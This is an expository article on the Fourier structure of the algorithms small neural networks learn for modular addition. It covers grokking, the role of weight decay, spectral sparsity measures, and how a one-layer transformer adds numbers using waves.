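# Fourier structure of the algorithms that small neural networks learn

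## Modular addition, grokking and the Fourier transform

Small neural networks that learn arithmetic often do it with sine and cosine waves. The best-studied case is modular addition, the task of predicting the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p. Researchers study it with the Fourier transform, which splits any list of numbers into waves. When they apply the transform to the weights of a trained network, they often find that a few waves account for nearly all of the weights. They study this task because they can check their results. It is small enough to test on every possible input, and the waves add up to an algorithm that a person can write down. The founding papers appeared between 2022 and 2024, and work from 2025 and 2026 has confirmed some of their findings and corrected others.

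### The task

For p = 7, the answer for the pair (5, 4) is 2, because 5 + 4 = 9 and 9 leaves remainder 2 after division by 7. Adding modulo 7 is like moving around a clock face with seven hours. The whole task is a table of p × p answers, which is 49 answers for p = 7 and 12,769 for p = 113, which several of the main studies use.

A network trains on only some of the pairs in this table, called the training set, and the remaining pairs form the test set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a small example modulo 5, in which the training set holds (1, 2) with answer 3, (1, 4) with answer 0 and (3, 4) with answer 2. A lookup table with those three entries is perfect on the training set but has no answer for the unseen pair (2, 4), for which the rule of addition gives 1. The lookup table and the addition rule are equally accurate on the training set, so researchers hold back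 a test set to distinguish them.

The network usually receives each number a as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a 1 in position a and 0 everywhere else. Any two of these vectors are equally far apart, so the input does not encode that 4 is next to 5, or that p − 1 is next to 0. Any circular order in a trained network therefore comes from training.

### Two network designs

The simpler design has two layers of weights. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, write it as

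f(a, b) = W σ(U e_a + V e_b)

Here e_a and e_b are the one-hot vectors, and U, V and W are matrices of learned weights. The activation function σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. Multiplying U by e_a picks out column a of U, so each hidden neuron looks up one number for a and one for b, adds them and applies σ. It then multiplies the result by p output weights, one for each candidate answer. Summing over all neurons gives p scores, called logits, and the network's answer is the candidate with the highest logit.

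Each neuron therefore has three lists of p numbers: its input weights for a, its input weights for b and its output weights. Each list has one entry for each number from 0 to p − 1, so we can take the Fourier transform of any of them.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, use the same list for both inputs and, in most experiments, the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, squares the sum instead, which makes the network simple enough to solve on paper.

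The other design is a one-layer transformer, a miniature of the architecture behind language models. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained one at p = 113, and much later work refers back to it. Its input is a sequence of three symbols (a, b and an equals sign), and it produces its answer at the equals sign, in four steps:

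1. The embedding matrix, W_E, turns each symbol into a vector of 128 learned numbers. The network adds another learned vector that marks the symbol's position.
2. Four attention heads bring information from a and b to the equals sign. Each head computes a weight for every position, with the weights summing to 1, and blends the vectors in those proportions.
3. A layer of 512 hidden neurons takes weighted sums of the result and applies ReLU.
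4. Two further matrices turn the neurons' activations into 113 logits.

A side path also carries the vector from step 2 around the hidden neurons. When Nanda and colleagues set that path to zero, accuracy did not change, so they could ignore it and multiply the last two matrices together. The product is the neuron-logit map, W_L, with 113 rows and 512 columns.

### Loss, weight decay and grokking

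Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce a loss, a number that measures error on the training set. The usual loss here is cross-entropy. The softmax function turns the logits into p probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by their sum. The loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right answer. Weight decay also shrinks each weight by a small fraction at every step. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, that fraction was 0.1%, the product of a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay setting of 1.

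Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported the effect that made these tasks popular. They trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network got almost all of the training set right in under 1,000 steps, but its test accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. They use "grokking" to mean such a jump in accuracy on unseen examples long after the network has fitted the training examples. Zhao measures the delay as the time to reach a chosen accuracy on the test set divided by the time to reach it on the training set, which is around 1,000 in this run. Power and colleagues found that grokking was typical when the training set was only just large enough for the network to generalise at all. With more data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together.

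Nanda and colleagues trained networks on modular addition using 30% of the pairs. The networks fitted these pairs early and reached nearly 100% accuracy on the rest after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. The wave-based solution grows in the weights well before test accuracy rises.

Researchers disagreed for some time about whether grokking needs weight decay. Power and colleagues found that networks trained with weight decay needed less than half as much data as those trained with most of the other changes they tried, but their million-step run used no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues saw grokking only with weight decay or another form of regularisation, which pushes a network towards simpler or more robust weights. Gromov's two-layer networks grokked without any regularisation, using plain gradient descent and a squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy.

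In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) traced the failures to rounding errors. Once a network has every training pair right, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy by scaling up its logits, which doesn't change its answers. Eventually the exponential of the right answer's logit is so large that adding the other answers' exponentials to it makes no difference in 32-bit arithmetic. The computed loss is then exactly zero, the gradient for the right answer vanishes and generalisation stops. Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows far more slowly. Networks without weight decay then grokked addition modulo 113 from 40% of the pairs, where ordinary softmax had left test accuracy at chance. Their weights grew substantially during training, so grokking does not require weights to shrink.

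The amount of weight decay still matters a great deal in practice. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a very small model grokked addition modulo 10 in 20% of runs with no weight decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0. Wang and colleagues saw the same rise and fall at other values. Without weight decay, their two-layer network memorised the training set, including labels they had deliberately corrupted, and scored 0 on the test set. At 0.0001 it generalised, and at 0.001 it failed to converge. These values cannot be compared across papers, because the effect also depends on the optimiser and the learning rate. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) proved a similar result for a much simpler model, in which one informative feature competes with many uninformative ones. Grokking can happen in this model without weight decay, but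 too much weight decay prevents the model from reaching the target accuracy.

The delay also depends on how the input numbers are encoded. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the one-hot vectors with random 14-digit binary codes, which make memorising harder, training and test accuracy on modular addition rose together. A network can therefore learn modular addition without grokking.

### The discrete Fourier transform

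Take any list of p real numbers u(0), u(1), …, u(p − 1), such as one neuron's input weights. The discrete Fourier transform compares the list with waves that complete a whole number of turns as x runs once around the clock. For frequency k it computes two sums over all x:

C_k = Σ u(x) cos(2πkx/p)

S_k = Σ u(x) sin(2πkx/p)

The cosine sum alone would miss a wave that starts a quarter of a turn later, and the sine sum catches it. Together they give an amplitude, A_k = (2/p) √(C_k² + S_k²), which is the height of the wave, and a phase φ_k, which is its shift. For odd p, the waves and the list's average rebuild the list exactly:

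u(x) = average + Σ A_k cos(2πkx/p + φ_k), with k running from 1 to (p − 1)/2

He and colleagues describe every neuron in this form. Many papers combine the two sums into one complex number, û(k) = C_k − iS_k, which equals Σ u(x) e^(−2πikx/p). Its magnitude is p/2 times the amplitude, and its angle is the phase.

The frequencies stop at (p − 1)/2 because higher ones repeat the lower ones. At position x, a wave with p − k turns has the angle 2π(p − k)x/p = 2πx − 2πkx/p, and for a whole number x, 2πx is x full turns. The cosine with p − k turns therefore equals the cosine with k turns at every position, and the sine has the same value with its sign flipped. The waves differ only between whole numbers, where the network has no inputs, so k and p − k count as one frequency. For p = 113, the numbers 1 to 112 pair off (1 with 112, 2 with 111 and so on) into 56 frequencies. One average, 56 amplitudes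 and 56 phases make 113 numbers, as many as the list had, and the transform loses no information.

### A wave and a spike

At p = 7 there are three nonzero frequencies, and the sums are short enough to do by hand. The table gives two lists, one a cosine of frequency 2 and the other a single spike at position 3.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, k = 2 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
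| Spike at 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the cosine, C_2 is the sum of the squares of the entries, which is 3.5, and S_2 is zero, so the amplitude at frequency 2 is (2/7) × 3.5 = 1. At frequencies 1 and 3 the positive and negative products cancel exactly, so both amplitudes are 0 and the only peak is at frequency 2.

For the spike, only x = 3 contributes to the sums, so C_k = cos(6πk/7) and S_k = sin(6πk/7). Their squares add up to 1 for every k, so all three amplitudes equal 2/7, or about 0.29. The three waves all peak at x = 3, where they and the average add up to 1/7 + 3 × 2/7 = 1. At every other position, the waves and the average add up to zero.

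An entry in a lookup table resembles the spike because it applies to only one input. A network that stores answers one at a time therefore needs weights that single out individual numbers, and such weights have sizeable components at many frequencies. Tao proved an exact version of this trade-off in *An uncertainty principle for cyclic groups of prime order*. For prime p, the number of nonzero entries in a list plus the number of nonzero values of û is at least p + 1, unless the whole list is zero. (The count includes k = 0 and treats k and p − k separately.) The spike at p = 7 meets the bound, with 1 + 7 = 8. At p = 113, a list of real numbers with ten nonzero entries must have at least 52 of the 56 frequencies present. But the theorem does not limit how small those components may be. Ten neighbouring entries of equal height still put most of their size into the low frequencies, so a roughly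 sparse spectrum does not by itself rule out a list with few nonzero entries.

### Why waves suit addition

Write the wave of frequency k as a complex number, χ_k(x) = e^(2πikx/p). This is a point on a circle of radius 1, at the angle 2πkx/p. Multiplying two such points adds their angles, which gives the rule

χ_k(a + b) = χ_k(a) χ_k(b)

Adding the angles also reduces the sum modulo p, because an extra p in the sum only adds k full turns. With p = 7 and k = 1, each step is about 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at about 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. The two angles add up to about 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after removing a full turn, which is the position of 2. A network works with real numbers, where the rule for adding angles becomes the identity cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and the corresponding identity for the sine.

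Wang and colleagues use a short argument about shifts to show that waves are the only patterns that behave this simply under addition. Suppose that moving one position along a list always multiplies its value by the same number ω. After p moves we are back at the start, so ω^p = 1. The p complex numbers that satisfy this equation give exactly the waves χ_k. They derive the waves from the statistics of the training pairs, without assuming in advance that Fourier analysis is relevant to the task.

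The waves can also score the answers. Zhao writes the ideal score for a candidate c, 1 if c is the right answer and 0 otherwise, as a sum over all frequencies. In real terms it is

1/p + (2/p) Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), with k running from 1 to (p − 1)/2

This is the spike from the last example, moved to c = a + b. The same set of waves works for every pair (a, b), whereas a lookup table would need p² entries. Zhao cautions that the identity proves only that a compact solution exists, not that gradient descent will find it. Nanda and colleagues' transformer did learn such a solution, using five of the 56 frequencies.

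## How the frequency content of a network is measured

Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies of their transformer (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) by taking Fourier transforms of its weight matrices and looking for peaks. Most later work does something similar, but papers differ in which part of the network they transform and how they condense the spectrum into a score. A perfect wave scores 1 under some conventions and 0.5 under others.

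### From a weight matrix to a spectrum

For the embedding matrix W_E at p = 113, the procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the object. W_E has 128 rows and one column for each of the 113 input numbers. It also has a column for the equals sign, which is not a number and has to be left out.
2. Choose the axis that runs over the numbers 0 to p − 1. The other axis, the 128 vector entries, has no natural order. Renumbering the entries here and in the next layer would leave every answer unchanged, so a wave along that axis would mean nothing.
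3. Transform each of the 128 rows, which gives a cosine sum C_k and a sine sum S_k for each frequency.
4. Pool the two sums by adding their squares, C_k² + S_k².
5. Add up the pooled values over the 128 rows and take the square root. This is the norm over the other axis, and it leaves one number for each of the 56 frequencies.
6. Pick the peaks.

The same steps apply to other parts of the network:

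| Object | Size at p = 113 | Transform over | Norm over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding matrix W_E | 128 × 113 | input number | 128 vector entries |
| Neuron-logit map W_L | 113 × 512 | candidate answer | 512 neurons |
| One list of a neuron's weights | 113 | the whole list | nothing |
| One neuron's activations | 113 × 113 | a and b | nothing |
| Logits | 113 × 113 × 113 | a and b | 113 candidate answers |

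The frequencies found depend on which part of the network is measured. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, W_E had six peaks but W_L had only five, and the sixth frequency played no significant part later in the network. A peak in the weights therefore doesn't prove that the network uses that frequency. Testing this requires removing the frequency and measuring the loss. For their other runs, Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies from W_L.

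*Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, a set of reading notes, explains that the transform of W_L gives two vectors with 512 entries for each frequency, one for the cosine and one for the sine. These vectors are the directions in the neurons' activations that feed the corresponding wave into the logits. For most frequencies, both vectors are close to zero.

### Two inputs at once

Activations and logits depend on both a and b, so they need a two-dimensional transform. For a table of values g(a, b), it is

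ĝ(j, k) = Σ Σ g(a, b) e^(−2πi(ja + kb)/p), summed over all a and b

Entry (j, k) of the transformed table measures the component of g that completes j cycles as a runs from 0 to p − 1 and k cycles as b does. If g depends only on a + b, entries can be nonzero only on the diagonal, where j = k. If g depends only on a − b, they can be nonzero only where j + k is 0 or p. If g depends only on a, they can be nonzero only where k = 0.

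Gromov applied this transform to one logit at a time. In a network trained by gradient descent with p = 97, the transform of the logit for the answer 6 had a single series of peaks, corresponding to a + b = 6. Gromov's hand-built solution had the same peaks, plus weak ones for 2a = 6, 2b = 6 and a − b = 6.

Nanda and colleagues used real-valued waves instead. They multiplied each of the 113 one-dimensional patterns in a (a constant, 56 cosines and 56 sines) by each of the 113 in b, giving 12,769 products. When they took the norm of each product's coefficients over the candidate answers, only 20 were large. These formed five groups of four, one for each key frequency. Each group contained cosine times cosine, cosine times sine, sine times cosine and sine times sine.

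The groups of four alone do not show whether the network adds or subtracts. The waves cos(α + β) and cos(α − β) use the same two products and differ only in a sign, which the norm discards. Telling them apart requires the signed coefficients or the complex version, which puts them in different places.

Activations can also contain frequencies that the weights lack. Take a neuron with a squared activation, as in Gromov's network, whose input weights are cosines of frequency k. With α = 2πka/p and β = 2πkb/p, its activation is

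(cos α + cos β)² = 1 + ½ cos 2α + ½ cos 2β + cos(α + β) + cos(α − β)

The weights contain only frequency k, but the activation also has waves of frequency 2k in a alone and in b alone.

*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) uses the Fourier fraction, which is the share of the hidden activations' variance that depends only on a + b. To compute it, one averages each neuron's activation over the pairs with the same sum, then divides the variance of those averages by the variance of the original activation. In the squared neuron above, the four waves have mean squares of 1/8, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/2, so its Fourier fraction is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, although Gromov's solution needs this kind of neuron. The score also doesn't measure sparsity, since a neuron that is active only when a + b = 6 has a Fourier fraction of 1 but contains every frequency.

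### Scores for a single list

Several scores measure how close one list of weights is to a single wave. They are easiest to compare when written in terms of each frequency's share of the power, s_k = A_k²/Σ A_j², where A_k is the amplitude of frequency k and the sum runs over all nonzero frequencies.

Wang and colleagues use the share of the largest frequency, which they write as

ρ = 2|û(τ)|² / Σ |û(k)|², with k running from 1 to p − 1

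Here τ is the nonzero frequency with the largest |û|. The factor of 2 is needed because a wave of frequency k has half its power at k and half at p − k. For a pure wave ρ is 1, and for a single spike it is 2/(p − 1), or about 0.018 at p = 113.

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) comes from physics, where it measures how localised a wave is. In terms of power shares it is

IPR = Σ s_k²

A pure wave has an inverse participation ratio (IPR) of 1. A list with 80% of its power at one frequency and 20% at another has an IPR of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the power is split equally among m frequencies, the IPR is 1/m, so its reciprocal gives an effective number of frequencies.

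The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how unequal the amplitudes are. Nanda and colleagues cite a 2009 comparison of sparsity measures by Hurley and Rickard for it but print no formula. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, gives one for n values sorted from smallest, v_1, to largest, v_n:

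G = 1 + 1/n − (2 / (n Σ v_i)) Σ (n + 1 − i) v_i

The Gini coefficient G is 0 if all values are equal. If m of the n values are equal and the rest are zero, G is 1 − m/n, so five equal peaks among 56 frequencies give about 0.91. The highest possible value depends on the modulus p. A pure wave scores 0.98 at p = 113 but only 0.67 at p = 7, where there are three frequencies, so Gini coefficients from different moduli are not directly comparable.

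The table gives all three scores for four lists of 113 numbers. The random list consists of independent draws from a normal distribution, and its scores are averages.

| List | Largest share, ρ | IPR | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure wave | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Five equal frequencies | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.91 |
| Random numbers | 0.08 | 0.035 | 0.29 |
| Single spike | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0 |

ρ and the IPR are better than the Gini coefficient for testing whether a neuron has a single frequency, because each changes by a factor of five between one frequency and five, while the Gini coefficient barely changes. The Gini coefficient is suited to testing whether a few frequencies stand out from the rest in a whole matrix. The natural baseline for a network before training is random weights rather than the spike.

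### Three versions of the inverse participation ratio

The IPR in the table uses pooled power and leaves out the constant term. Many papers instead apply the formula to all p values of the complex transform:

IPR = Σ |û(k)|⁴ / (Σ |û(k)|²)², with k running from 0 to p − 1

A wave's power splits equally between frequencies k and p − k, so a pure wave scores 0.5. A list of identical numbers scores 1 because all its power is in the constant term, even though it contains no wave.

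A third version treats the cosine and sine terms of each frequency as separate entries, so the score depends on phase. For the wave cos(2πkx/p + φ), the cosine term has a share cos²φ of the power and the sine term has sin²φ, so the IPR is cos⁴φ + sin⁴φ. This is 1 at a phase of 0, 0.625 at 30 degrees and 0.5 at 45 degrees. Shifting a wave can therefore halve its score without changing its frequency. For single-frequency waves with random phases, the score averages 0.75.

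Published figures mix these versions:

- Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, define the IPR for each of a neuron's three lists of weights and average the three. They give the range as 1/p to 1.
- *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives the IPR of an exact wave solution as 1, which fits the pooled version.
- *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) follows Doshi and colleagues but uses only the weights for a. It sums over all p complex values, and gives 0.5 for a single-frequency neuron and about 0.02 to 0.03 for unstructured weights.

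The choice between the complex Fourier transform and separate sine and cosine entries matters most when a paper reports an inverse participation ratio (IPR) near 0.5. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared networks that grokked addition modulo 113 with networks that learned it without a delay. The mean IPRs were 0.43 and 0.53, respectively, and they interpreted values around 0.5 as a sign that each neuron holds the sine and cosine of one frequency. In the complex version, a pure wave scores 0.5, so both sets of neurons would be nearly pure. In the separate version, pure neurons with random phases would average 0.75, so the same values would suggest considerable mixing. A list of odd length that averages zero cannot exceed 0.5 under the complex transform, so the 0.53 suggests that a constant term or the separate version played some part. The comparison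 between the two kinds of training is more reliable than either absolute value because both used the same formula.

A score averaged over a neuron's lists doesn't show whether the lists share a frequency. A neuron whose input weights have frequency 3 and whose output weights have frequency 5 still gets the top score, because each list is a perfect wave. To identify a single-frequency neuron, one also has to check that the frequencies match.

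Scores based on correlation can also depend on a wave's phase. *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026) correlates each neuron's activations over all p² inputs with sin(2πka/p) and with cos(2πka/p), and uses the larger correlation as the neuron's score. A perfect wave in a with a phase of 45 degrees therefore scores 0.71 instead of 1. Taking the square root of the sum of the squared correlations would remove this effect. But both reference waves depend only on a, so an activation equal to cos(2πk(a + b)/p) would still have zero correlation with either, and detecting it requires the two-dimensional transform.

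### One neuron or the whole network

A spectrum summed over all neurons can look flat even when every neuron has only one frequency. Suppose a network at p = 7 has three neurons, and their weights are waves of equal amplitude with frequencies 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Each neuron has ρ = 1, but the summed spectrum has three equal entries and so a Gini coefficient of 0. A neuron whose weights are zero for all but one input also has a Gini coefficient of 0.

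A low Gini coefficient for a network's summed spectrum doesn't show that its neurons lack a clear frequency. He and colleagues trained a network with 512 hidden neurons at p = 23, and every neuron settled on one frequency, but together the neurons covered all 11. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), a network with 1,024 neurons learned a task equivalent to addition modulo 15, and its single-frequency neurons were spread almost evenly over the available frequencies. *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* reports clusters of about 10 neurons for each of 48 frequencies. The coefficient would be close to zero in all three cases. Scoring each neuron first and then looking at the distribution of scores avoids mistaking a mix of single-frequency neurons for neurons with no clear frequency.

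Nanda and colleagues report Gini coefficients for whole matrices. Their network trained on 70% of the pairs had three key frequencies. Three equal peaks would give a coefficient of 0.95, and the measured values were 0.91 for W_L and 0.80 for W_E. The values were far lower in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the coefficient for W_E was 0.20 to 0.26, although these networks answered at least 99.95% of test pairs correctly. A sum of waves still explained 86% to 89% of the variation in their logits, so someone who looked only at W_E would have missed most of the wave structure.

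A Gini coefficient is easier to interpret alongside a baseline. For a random matrix with 128 rows it is about 0.03, because taking the norm over many rows evens out the differences between frequencies. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) compares trained weights with random weights, fixed random Fourier features and a shuffled copy of the trained weights. The trained weights scored more than three times as high as the random Fourier features, and shuffling brought the score down to the random level. Shuffling changes only the positions of the weights, so the high score came from how they were arranged, not from their sizes.

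### Fourier Frequency Density and Fourier Coefficient Ratio

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) introduced two scores for a whole matrix, designed to keep sines and cosines separate. Here, μ_k is the norm of the cosine terms at frequency k, ν_k is the norm of the sine terms, and n is the number of frequencies.

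The Fourier Frequency Density (FFD) is the fraction of terms that exceed a cut-off η, relative to the largest term of the same kind:

FFD = (number of k with μ_k > η max μ + number of k with ν_k > η max ν) / 2n

They set η to 0.5 and used p = 97, which has 48 frequencies. Five strong frequencies with equal sine and cosine components give an FFD of 10/96, or about 0.10, and a flat spectrum gives 1. A sparse spectrum therefore has a low FFD but a high Gini coefficient.

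The Fourier Coefficient Ratio (FCR) measures the balance between sines and cosines:

FCR = (1/n) Σ min(μ_k/ν_k, ν_k/μ_k)

The Fourier coefficient ratio (FCR) is 1 if the sine and cosine components are equal in size at every frequency, and close to 0 if one kind dominates everywhere. Furuta and colleagues wanted both this score and the Fourier frequency density (FFD) because networks trained on multiplication kept all their frequencies, so their FFD stayed at 1 while their FCR fell.

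Both scores can mislead when a matrix has only a few strong frequencies. If a matrix held one strong cosine and faint noise, all 48 sine terms could pass the cut-off for sines, because it is relative to the largest sine. FFD would then be (1 + 48)/96, or 0.51, for a matrix with one frequency. FCR gives every frequency the same weight, however weak. If five key frequencies were pure cosines and the other 43 held balanced noise, FCR would still be 43/48, or 0.90.

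The paper's example code also differs from its formulas. The printed formula sums over only the first half of the input numbers, while the code sums over all of them. The code's version is the one to use, because over half the range the waves aren't independent and a pure wave would leak into other frequencies. The code also labels the cosine terms "sin" and the sine terms "cos". This doesn't affect FFD or FCR, which treat the two alike, but it matters for any claim about which is larger.

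### Fit to a formula

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how well a proposed formula reproduces a quantity y. If ŷ is the formula's value and ȳ the mean of y, then

FVE = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) can test whether the waves are combined in the right way, while sparsity scores only measure whether there are few of them. Nanda and colleagues fitted about 1.44 million logits with a weighted sum of the waves cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), one for each key frequency k. The sum had five adjustable coefficients and explained 95% of the variance. They also fitted each neuron's activation with a polynomial of degree two in sines and cosines of a single frequency. This explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons.

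An FVE depends on what one subtracts from the logits first. Adding the same number to all 113 logits for a pair leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it adds variance if the number differs from pair to pair. If half the variance came from such shifts, a formula that predicted every probability perfectly could have an FVE of only 50%. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) therefore subtracts each pair's mean logit before computing the share of variance that the five key frequencies explain.

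Comparing a network with exact addition can also be misleading. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) applies the two-dimensional Fourier transform to p × p matrices, converts the squared magnitudes of the coefficients into shares P(u, v) of their total, and computes the entropy of those shares, −Σ P log P. Exact addition spreads its power evenly over p entries, so its entropy is log p, or 4.57 at p = 97. A network that adds correctly with five equally strong frequencies would have power in only ten entries and an entropy of log 10, or 2.30. An entropy lower than that of exact addition therefore doesn't show that the network is wrong, nor does a higher one prove that it has memorised.

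### When a frequency counts as key

Nanda and colleagues define the key frequencies of their other runs as those with "nontrivial coefficients" in W_L, but give no numerical threshold. This works if the peaks are far above all the other coefficients, but in some spectra they are not.

Suppose five frequencies at p = 113 have norms of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 3, and the other 51 have norms of 0.5. Someone looking for a gap in the norms would count five key frequencies. A cut-off at half the largest norm, like the one in FFD, leaves three. Applying the same rule to the squared norms leaves two.

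*The Order Is The Message* (2026) counts a frequency as significant if its share of the power exceeds 10/p, which is 0.088 at p = 113. In the example, this also gives three significant frequencies when k and p − k are pooled. Such a rule behaves oddly on flatter spectra. Eleven equal peaks would all count, but if there were twelve, none would count because each would have a share of 0.083.

The choice of cut-off affects any score that uses the key frequencies. One of Nanda and colleagues' networks, trained on 80% of the pairs, had only two listed key frequencies, 38 and 41, which explained 63.9% of the variance in its logits. For the networks trained on other fractions between 40% and 90%, the key frequencies explained 91% to 99%. The network trained on 80% still answered more than 99.95% of test pairs correctly. A weaker frequency below the cut-off might account for part of the gap in explained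 variance, but the explained variance alone is not enough to tell.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) ranks the 15 frequencies at p = 31 by their total power in the first layer, then measures test accuracy as it keeps or removes the top one, the top two and so on. As a control, it does the same with randomly chosen frequencies, averaged over 20 draws. The result is a curve that shows how quickly accuracy changes as frequencies are added or removed, rather than a count that depends on a fixed threshold.

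## How a one-layer transformer adds with waves

Nanda and colleagues found that their transformer does the same calculation at each of its five key frequencies. It places a and b on a circle, adds their angles and compares the result with every candidate answer. They call this Fourier multiplication. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls it the Clock algorithm, because people do the same thing when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1.

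### The algorithm

Let w = 2πk/p, the angle that a wave of frequency k covers in one step. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and turn b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine them with the addition formulas:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. Compare the result with each candidate answer c:

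   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

4. Do this for every key frequency and add up the results, each with its own weight. The total is the logit for c.

When p is prime, the cosine in step 3 equals 1 only if c is the right answer, because a + b − c is a multiple of p only for that c.

Where Nanda and colleagues introduce the algorithm, they misprint a term in the formula for cos(w(a + b)), writing cos(wa) cos(wa) instead of cos(wa) cos(wb). Setting b = 0 shows the error, because the formula should then give cos(wa) but the misprinted version gives its square. The correct formula appears later in the same paper.

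### Working out 3 + 5 modulo 7

Take p = 7 and k = 2, so that w is two sevenths of a full turn, or about 102.9 degrees. Three steps of this size reach 308.6 degrees. Five steps reach 514.3 degrees, which is 154.3 after removing a full turn. Step 1 therefore gives

cos 3w = 0.62, sin 3w = −0.78

cos 5w = −0.90, sin 5w = 0.43

and step 2 gives

cos 8w = 0.62 × (−0.90) − (−0.78) × 0.43 = −0.22

sin 8w = (−0.78) × (−0.90) + 0.62 × 0.43 = 0.97

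These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 1, and 8 does leave remainder 1 after division by 7. Step 3 multiplies −0.22 by the cosine for each candidate, multiplies 0.97 by the sine, and adds the two products:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(wc) | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| sin(wc) | 0.00 | 0.97 | −0.43 | −0.78 | 0.78 | 0.43 | −0.97 |
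| Logit | −0.22 | **1.00** | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |

The right answer, 1, has the highest logit. The next highest logits belong to 4 and 5 rather than 0 and 2, because 4 and 5 are the closest numbers to 1 on the circle at frequency 2.

The size of the logits matters as well as their order. Softmax turns this row into a probability of only 31% for the right answer. If the network multiplied all seven logits by 10, the probability would rise to 96%. With a larger modulus, the closest wrong answers have logits nearer to that of the right answer. At p = 113 and frequency 14, a candidate 8 away from the right answer scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, which is why the network adds up several frequencies.

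### Storing the waves

In step 1, the network can look up the cosines and sines instead of computing them, because training can store any values in the embedding matrix W_E. Each wave has its own direction in the 128-entry vector, meaning that one fixed weighted sum of the entries gives cos(wa) and another gives sin(wa). If we plot these two sums against each other, the 113 numbers lie on a circle.

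Step 2 is harder because it multiplies a wave in a by a wave in b. A matrix can only rescale its inputs and add them up, so the products have to come from the transformer's nonlinear parts, which are the attention heads and the hidden neurons.

### How an attention head multiplies

At the equals sign, each head divides its attention weight between a, b and the equals sign itself. The equals sign gets only 0.1% to 0.4% on average, and Nanda and colleagues found that removing this share didn't affect performance, so the head in effect splits its weight between a and b.

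The head bases the split on a score for each number. The equals sign never changes, so the score depends only on the number, and we can write it as a lookup table C with 113 entries. With two positions, softmax reduces to an S-shaped curve:

weight on a = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C(a) − C(b))))

In all four heads, C was close to a wave of a single frequency. The fits explained between 92% and 99% of its variance. The difference C(a) − C(b) ranged from roughly −5 to 5, far enough for the curve to flatten at both ends, but a straight line still explained 97.5% of the variance. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the curve with that line, the test loss fell slightly, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷. The attention weights are therefore close to linear in the waves:

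weight on a ≈ ½ + r (cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + s (sin(wa) − sin(wb))

The two constants r and s differ from head to head:

| Head | Frequency | r | s | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | −0.26 | −0.14 | 99.0% |
| 1 | 42 | 0.27 | −0.04 | 98.5% |
| 2 | 52 | 0.29 | −0.05 | 99.1% |
| 3 | 42 | −0.26 | 0.04 | 97.9% |

The head then multiplies these weights by what it copies from each position, and this produces the products. Suppose that it copies sin(wa) from the first position and sin(wb) from the second, and that s = 0. Its output is

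½ (sin(wa) + sin(wb)) + r (cos(wa) − cos(wb)) (sin(wa) − sin(wb))

Multiplying out the last two brackets gives −sin(w(a + b)), as step 2 requires, plus waves in a alone and in b alone at twice the frequency. If the head copies cosines instead, it produces −cos(w(a + b)) but also an equally large −cos(w(a − b)), which the rest of the network has to cancel.

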